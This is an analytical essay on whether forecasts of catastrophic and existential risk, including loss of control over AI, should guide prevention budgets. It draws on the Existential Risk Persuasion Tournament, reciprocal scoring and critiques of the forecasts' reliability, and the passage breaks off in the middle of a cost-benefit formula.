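# Should forecasts of catastrophic risk guide how money is spent on reducing it?

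## What it takes to get from a probability to a budget

A forecast of catastrophic risk is an estimate of the probability that an event such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large share of humanity. Researchers collect these estimates from subject experts and from people with good forecasting records, and some of them hope that governments and charitable funders will use them to decide how much to spend on prevention and on which hazards. Critics say the estimates are too unreliable for that. The dispute is partly about the quality of the forecasts, but even a perfect forecast leaves out most of what a spending decision depends on.

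Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on reducing the risk of one of two catastrophes. The first has a 4% chance of happening this century, which the money would reduce to 3.96%. The second has a 2% chance, which the money would reduce to 1.9%. If the two would do equal harm, the government should spend the money on the second, because that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.04. An official who had seen only the forecasts would probably have chosen the first.

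### The quantities between forecast and budget

The 4% and the 2% are baseline risks, or the probability of each catastrophe if nobody takes any further measures. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses the term "addressability" for how much a hazard responds to investment. Here it means the number of percentage points by which a given sum reduces the probability.

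*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes having forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without a policy, then comparing policies by how much they reduce that probability per dollar. The reduction should be measured in percentage points, not as a fraction of the original risk. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, though both are 50% cuts. Some risks are high but can't be reduced at all. The paper gives the example of an accurate prediction that a solar storm will destroy everyone tomorrow, which no amount of spending could prevent.

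Suppose each of the two catastrophes would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population. Multiplying the probability of each catastrophe by this harm gives its expected loss, which the government spends money to reduce.

| | The 4% risk | The 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before spending | 32 million deaths | 16 million deaths |
| Points removed by $100 million | 0.04 | 0.1 |
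| Expected deaths averted | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost per expected death averted | about $313 | $125 |

A different death toll can reverse the choice. If the likelier catastrophe, with its 4% risk, would kill 2.4 billion people, spending the same $100 million on reducing that risk would avert 960,000 expected deaths, and it would take priority.

Counting deaths is only one way of valuing what the money prevents. Governments often assign a sum, the value of a statistical life, to each expected death that a measure averts, so that they can compare the measure's benefit with its cost. Other people think extinction is far worse than the number of its victims suggests, because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. In standard expected-utility reasoning, an outcome with a 10% chance counts for a tenth of its value. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk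 probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if someone gives extinction a nearly infinite negative value, any probability above zero outweighs everything else in the budget. The forecast then hardly affects the decision, and skill at forecasting gives nobody special authority to decide how bad extinction would be.

A funder must also know what others already spend. The first money spent on a hazard usually pays for the cheapest and most obvious precautions, so an extra million tends to achieve less where billions have already been spent. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for global spending on AI risk in 2020 with $5.2 billion that the United States spent on reducing nuclear threats. The AI figure is old, but the gap shows why marginal allocation, which divides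 extra money given what people already spend, can favor a different risk from absolute allocation, which divides the whole budget as if nobody had yet spent anything. A person could consistently want nuclear risk to have the larger share of the total and still want to spend the next $10,000 on AI risk.

The question officials ask affects how much money they consider moving. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a society that spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids. Officials who regard this spending as settled will ask only where new money should go, while those who treat it as one more option might decide to move some or all of it to reducing the risk of engineered pandemics. Karger and colleagues argue that if the aim is to save the most lives, the existing programme should get no special protection.

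Cost also matters, but the measure with the lowest cost per point of risk removed is not always the one to buy. In another of their examples, one policy costs $1 million and removes one point of risk, a second costs $100 million and removes two, and a third costs $1 billion and removes five. The $1 million policy removes by far the most risk per dollar. But a government that can spend up to $100 million and must choose one policy should take the $100 million policy, because it leaves less risk. The extra $99 million removes one more point. If it would remove more than one point from another hazard of equal harm, the government should instead choose the $1 million policy and spend the rest on that hazard.

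A government's budget doesn't show every burden a policy imposes. A rule against releasing AI models openly might cost the treasury very little, while most of the burden falls on the companies and users who would have benefited from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to argue that measures that impose large and uneven burdens need an explanation that the people bearing them can assess.

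A forecaster's probability is often not the baseline risk. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 2% has usually allowed for the precautions that people will take as the danger becomes clearer. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of asteroids. If astronomers found a large one on a collision course, governments would try to divert it, and a forecaster who expects them to succeed will report a probability near zero. That low number depends on asteroid defence, so it does not show that the defence is unnecessary. One can at least imagine a world without asteroid defence, but the commenter doubts that anyone can imagine AI development without safety work. Making a system do what its user wants is part of making a product that sells, so no clean line separates safety work from ordinary development. The comment is a fair warning against treating a headline probability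 as the baseline, but it seems too pessimistic as an objection to all use of forecasts. A funder weighing one particular measure needs the probability with and without that measure, and can leave ordinary product development in both.

### Which event, and what kind of probability

Two forecasts are comparable only if they are about the same event. In the main forecasting studies, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The largest tournament on extinction risk counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would make a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, contrasts their definition with the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty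 times as many deaths. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organisation RAND, set no death toll and define the term as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale".

The probability depends heavily on whether the forecast covers any catastrophe or only extinction. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the tournament's totals for all causes up to 2100. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, put the chance of catastrophe at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while experts put them at 20% and 6%. The two groups differ about twofold on catastrophe and sixfold on extinction, so a funder who cares mainly about extinction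 faces a much wider disagreement than one who cares about any catastrophe.

These are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief based on judgment. A car insurer can use firmer evidence, such as records of past accidents among similar drivers. Asteroid researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Nobody has a comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI, so a forecaster who says 3% is reporting a degree of belief formed by weighing the arguments. Expected loss can still be calculated from that number in the same way as from any other probability, but the calculation doesn't show how much confidence the result deserves.

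### What it means to inform policy

People who argue over whether forecasts should "inform policy" may have different uses in mind. A forecast can help rank risks, help set the amount to spend, or trigger action when the probability crosses a threshold. An error that makes a forecast useless for one of these purposes may not matter for another.

Ranking risks depends on how their forecasts compare, so if people who think hard about rare disasters overstate all of them fivefold, the order does not change. Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, and that the tournament's figures may be too high or too low, but that it is still worth documenting how they compare. However, forecasters may exaggerate one hazard and not another, which could change the order. In the example of the two risks, if the fractions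 that the money removes stay the same, the 2% risk keeps its priority unless its true probability is below 0.8% or the other's is above 10%, which would mean that one of the forecasts was wrong by a factor of more than two and a half.

The absolute level of a forecast matters when setting a budget. If every forecast doubles, the expected loss doubles, and so does the benefit of removing any given fraction of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction under transformative AI, illustrates how large the resulting sums can be. In its model, a benevolent planner chooses between a future with risky AI and one in which abundance is certain but people give up a share of their consumption every year, forever. Even with catastrophe probabilities of about 1%, which the paper matches to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimate, the planner would give up at least 10% of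 consumption a year. That 10% is what complete safety would be worth if money could buy it. A funder also needs to know how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, so the comparison alone does not support the paper's conclusion that the world underinvests colossally in AI safety.

With a trigger, all that matters is whether the probability is above or below a threshold. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* accepts a one-off extinction risk at the moment of AI takeover only if it is below 0.28%. Narayanan and Kapoor give the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover several decades and many routes to disaster, but both medians are above the threshold, so the eightfold difference between them does not change the decision. Disagreement within the groups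 does matter, since a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the threshold. The threshold also depends on the type of risk. If AI brings a continuing danger that grows with consumption, the planner in the same model does not accept it at any level.

Other decisions hardly depend on the forecast. At $125 per expected death averted, spending on the 2% risk would be good value by almost any standard. If the forecast were a thousand times too high, the cost would rise to $125,000, still far below the $7 million per life that *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* assumes. So a government that counts deaths worldwide could overestimate the probability a thousandfold and still be right to spend the money, but an error of two and a half times would lead it to spend on the wrong hazard. This assumes that $100 million removes a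 twentieth of the risk, which may be the least certain figure in the example. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say more generally that how much forecasts improve a choice depends on which options are politically available and on how much each option's estimated benefit changes with the probability.

### How the question arose

The idea of using forecasts to direct spending owes much to a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which large numbers of people forecast world events and organisers scored their accuracy. The tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that clearly beat the baselines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Most of the questions resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. In March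 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed extending the method to threats to humanity as a whole, but conceded that the questions most useful to policymakers may take decades to resolve. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without materially changing each other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The US Congress also passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years.

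Morris, writing with the institute about its next steps, admitted that it is not always obvious how policymakers should use the forecasts, and suggested asking how likely a catastrophe would be under different policies and using the answers in a cost-benefit analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor objected more fundamentally in 2024. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions, but say governments should not use them in AI policy because nobody can justify the numbers to the people whose freedom or income a policy would reduce.

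Karger answers in the interview that officials and legislators already act on beliefs about how large these risks are but seldom state them, so a published figure at least gives opponents something to disagree with. This argument is most persuasive about ranking, since anyone dividing a fixed budget has to set priorities whether or not someone writes down a probability. It helps less with a ban on some line of AI development, because Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction, and an official's unstated guess meets that burden no better than a published one.

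## How forecasts of catastrophe are made, and how far they can be trusted

Most of the catastrophe and extinction figures given so far come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimate the probabilities of threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Before that, anyone who wanted such numbers had to collect scattered guesses, such as the table of personal estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls that earlier writers on AI risk had defined it as anything from people finding the technology annoying to the end of humanity. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, some of them three pages long.

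Each participant first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, then in mixed ones. Finally, each team read another team's writing, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, adds that the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning as well as for forecasting.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

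Tournament organisers usually encourage careful answers by paying for accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Another, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under either rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Neither rule helps much with a question about 2100, because most participants would be dead before anyone could pay them, or with a question about extinction, because nobody would be left to pay them if it happened.

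XPT used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that do not communicate. Each member predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the smaller the squared distance between the two. A member who expects the other team to research the question properly can best predict its median by estimating the truth, and so has a reason to do the research too.

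This only works if people expect effort from each other. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always works hard, and expect everyone who works hard to reach the same figure, they can win only by working hard too.

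The paper's more general model has a forecaster spend effort *e* on getting a signal about an unknown quantity θ and then submit a forecast *f*. Her payoff is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is an average of her estimate of θ and her estimate of f̄, weighted by α and π. Since everyone's signal is centred on θ, her own signal is her best estimate of both, and she reports it. A larger prize makes it worth her while to get a more precise signal.

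The result depends on the signals being centred on the truth. If every signal were too high by the same amount, the forecasters would report similar numbers, all too high, and still win prizes. Extra effort would only bring them into closer agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumption holds for AI because they do not expect more research to bring anyone closer to the right answer. They also point out that XPT's published medians give participants in later tournaments an obvious number to copy.

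Karger and colleagues discuss several reasons why forecasters might not report their true beliefs. A forecaster might leave out something that she thinks only she has noticed. If the other team has 50 members, each with an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should normally use it. This assumes that whoever finds it tells the rest of the team, since one person can't shift a median. She might also expect the others to be biased and adjust her answer to match. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting only people who have already shown good calibration, which is difficult for events unlike any they have forecast before. They recommend anonymous teams, visible contributions to the discussion and outside judges for the written reasoning to prevent laziness and collusion.

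Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised test in June 2021. The researchers asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would be known by the end of the month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, which is reciprocal scoring. A control group could win only by lottery. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 with prizes for accuracy, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On another measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than prizes for accuracy, at −0.51 against −0.61.

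This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality. But the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, on questions with plenty of data and an answer a few weeks away. On XPT's long-run questions, nobody was rewarded for matching the actual outcome. Participants also gave their own probability separately from their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the reciprocal score depended on the predictions. The headline medians therefore summarize opinions that participants had no direct financial incentive to get right. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's review of the results, argues that this is not a serious problem, because reasonable people with good records can give honest answers without payment. That seems right, but it doesn't show that their answers are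 accurate.

### What the forecasters concluded

The table gives the median forecasts for AI, with the same thresholds for catastrophe and extinction as before.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

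The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

Which hazard ranks highest depends on whether the forecast is for catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). A funder who accepted these forecasts would still have to decide whether to plan for catastrophe or extinction.

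The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks, but this is weak evidence for the lower numbers. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know how their colleagues think. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

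### Why months of argument changed so few minds

The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other and converge, but their views hardly changed. In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they ran little risk of embarrassment. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate looks like a bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely thought that AI would become dangerous after 2030 would show the same pattern.

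Participants also complained about the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over dozens of questions and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the original point by then, and another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so more willing to take extinction seriously. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The expert medians may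 therefore differ noticeably from what a random sample of AI researchers would forecast.

A better format would probably not have produced agreement, judging by a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and ended up understanding each other's arguments well. They also searched for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Karger expects the answer to the best single question they found to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25.

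The two groups disagreed less on two related questions than on their headline numbers. The sceptics put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, against 40% in the concerned group. So a large part of the dispute is about timing. A sceptic therefore has reason to fund precautions that take a long time to develop, even if they think the risk by 2100 is close to zero.

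### A change in the question that moved the answer 750,000-fold

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin toss, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

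An error this large would overwhelm almost any calculation of what to spend. In the earlier example of the 2% risk, each expected death averted cost $125. The spending would still be worthwhile if the forecast were a thousand times too high, but if it were 750,000 times too high, each expected death averted would cost about $94 million.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Examples of lightning and presidents draw people towards tiny probabilities. Percentages may draw them towards larger ones, since people seldom use percentages below 1% in daily life. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be. The institute changed the examples and the format together, so its result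 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Nobody had run the same comparison on XPT's experts and superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The critic who had raised the point replied that a six-order-of-magnitude effect could shrink a great deal and still matter. Under the other format, the superforecasters' estimate might fall by a factor of a thousand, from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. A shift that large seems unlikely given the care they put into their answers, but it would be easy to test. Until someone does, the absolute level of these forecasts deserves less trust than their ranking.

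### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

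| Actual outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, which is a reason not to give their risk estimates more weight just because they seemed right about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more change in their own field than other people do,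 which would make their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving fast and less accurate when it isn't.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. They did far better than educated members of the public, who came 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

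The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with the same person's estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. With only 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, but for now a good short-run record gives little reason to prefer one person's long-run forecast over another's.

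The superforecasters' poor results on AI progress might still suggest that their extinction forecast was too low. A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if superforecasters had been certain that AGI was coming, most of the disagreement would have remained. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion because most of the few participants the institute recontacted in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, did not want to change their forecasts.

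### Forecasts in 2026

XPT's numbers are now four years old, but the institute has more recent forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute used the same threshold for catastrophe as in XPT but asked for separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

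The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe as 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures are 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause this century at 15%, and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share of the risk is about 30%.

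The 10% estimate for rapid progress is close to the 12% that XPT's experts gave in 2022 without any condition on progress. This suggests that the fast progress since 2022 has not raised expert estimates of catastrophe much. But the two groups are made up of different people, so the comparison can't show whether any individual has become more or less worried.

Splitting the forecast by scenario makes it more useful to a funder. A single figure of, say, 5% doesn't show whether the forecaster expects slow progress and great danger or fast progress and moderate danger. A funder can combine the panel's two figures with their own view of how fast AI is advancing. For example, a funder who thinks rapid progress is 75% likely, and ignores anything between the two scenarios, would get 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. Both ends of the 2% to 10% range are medians, so the range doesn't show how much the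 experts disagree.

### Whether anyone can know these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor published their objections two years before that survey, but the objections apply to it equally. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but argue that nobody has given a good reason to believe any particular number for extinction from AI. They recognise three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic: by pointing to similar past events, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by showing a record of good judgment.

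A reference class is a set of similar past events that forecasters use to estimate a probability. Car insurers have excellent reference classes, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by only 20%. Even a country leaving the eurozone, which had never happened, resembles other broken agreements and currency changes. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor find that none of these has any bearing on the main source of uncertainty, which is whether someone will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it.

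Large amounts of data don't necessarily make a forecast reliable. titotal gives the example of terrorism, for which researchers have recorded the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The tolls follow a pattern called a power law, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, from one death to thousands, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the extrapolated line would make that probability at least a thousand times smaller, and the data don't rule one out.

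Theory can sometimes support a forecast when data can't. Besides extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones, physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would ruin global agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated when AGI might arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. These estimates don't address loss of control, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them much shakier than the asteroid model. They also read the reasons that XPT's participants wrote down and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

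A forecaster's good record on one kind of question is not, by itself, a reason to trust their forecasts on a different kind. If someone who forecasts elections well announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, their record gives no one a reason to expect aliens. XPT's null result supports this point, since the institute found no relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about catastrophe.

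The essay's other arguments, about bias, are less convincing. People who fear AI are plausibly more likely to study AI risk or take up forecasting, which would make the estimates too high. But Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimate. That may be a fair standard for a ban, but a funder dividing a budget needs to know about errors in both directions.

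They also argue that scoring rules reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts zero on an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between several low probabilities should report one near the top of the range. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that the true chance is 1% or 1 in a million. The best report under the logarithmic rule is the average, about 0.5%. That looks high beside 1 in a million, but it is also the figure a funder needs to work out an expected loss, because there is an even chance that the danger really is 1%.

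### How many questions it takes to expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that you can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they overstate small risks. They compare two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability each time, and both report it, except that G reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average score.

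To see where the hundred million comes from, write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The forecasts differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions. On such a question F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

which averages about ε/4. Over all questions the average advantage is therefore ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the luck in an average over N questions is around √(0.1/N). For this to be smaller than an advantage of order ε², N must be of order 1/ε⁴, which is 10⁸. They leave out constant factors, and including them raises the answer to about two billion.

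However, they assume that F and G answer different questions. Nearly all the luck in the comparison comes from this assumption, because one may happen to get more predictable events than the other. In a tournament, F and G would normally answer the same questions. They would give identical forecasts and get identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions would not affect the comparison.

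What remains is the questions with *p* below ε. On each of these F gains about ε − p if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(ε/p) if it does. The difference between their scores has a variance of about ε/4 on such a question, or ε²/4 averaged over all questions. For a 95% chance of F coming out ahead, the expected advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference. Squaring 1.645 gives 2.7, so

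N ≈ 2.7 × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε²

or about 108,000 questions. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the advantage and the variance are both ε/4, and N is 10.8/ε, or about 1,080.

These figures are a little too low, because the calculation treats the total score as normally distributed. In a set of 1,080 such questions, only five or six events are expected, and one or two more could reverse the result. Using a Poisson distribution for the number of events gives about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 when the true probabilities run from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, the same change reduces the trillion to roughly a hundred thousand.

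So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic exaggeration of this kind undetectable. A tournament with 1,400 questions about rare events would be expensive but possible, and it could identify people who never give a probability below 1%. Organisers could ask about unusual weather, industrial accidents and sudden political collapses. They would have to choose largely independent events, because a thousand questions about the effects of one war would provide far less information than the calculation assumes.

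Passing such a test would show that a forecaster doesn't overstate rare events in general, but it would not validate their forecast of extinction from AI. The same person might be well calibrated about floods and ten times too high about AI, and nobody can assemble a thousand independent cases of humanity building superintelligence. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none occurred, we could be fairly sure that the figure was too high, because if it were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With AI there is only one case, and almost everyone predicts survival. If humanity survives to 2100, that would barely favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3%, because both made survival very likely.

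### What happens without a number

Karger's point that officials already act on unstated beliefs about these risks also applies to critics of forecasting. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they call the forecasts unreliable, yet write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim compares how likely extinction is under two policies, and it rests on no better reference class than the forecasts do. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can choose measures that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such measures exist, but the same reader asked whether policies should not also turn out well if the risk is high.

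titotal describes a related argument that is popular among effective altruists. Most people can't say what the population of Tanzania is, but they know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and a rough guess brings that knowledge into the discussion. titotal answers that the populations of countries have natural limits, which keep a bad guess from being too far out, while the probability of extinction could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The college graduates whose answers differed by a factor of 750,000 are the best evidence for this view. It is weaker as a description of people who spent months on the question and whose group medians differed by a factor of eight.

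Numbers at least make it clearer what people mean. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez remarks that someone who calls AI risk high might mean 2%, 40% or 80%. Readers can still misjudge a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by presenting a 15% chance of doom as a sign of optimism about technology.

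Stating a forecast as a number also lets others see when it was wrong. In 2022 many superforecasters thought that recent progress in AI was mostly hype. If they had said so only in words, they could now claim to have meant something milder. But they gave a 2.3% chance to the result that AI systems later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad, so everyone can see how badly they misjudged it. Karger compares this with inflation forecasting. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected inflation predictions since the 1960s, which lets economists track how expectations change and how accurate they are.

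The comparison with inflation works for only some forecasts of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. These forecasts can therefore be checked during the forecasters' careers, and funders could reasonably give more weight to whoever does well. Forecasts of extinction will never be tested in that way, and nobody has yet shown that skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over to predicting extinction.

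## Putting a money value on a forecast risk

Governments already put a price on small chances of death when they decide whether to require safer cars or cleaner air. They can apply the same method to a forecast of catastrophe. The benefit of a measure is

p × D × f × V ÷ (1 + r)^t

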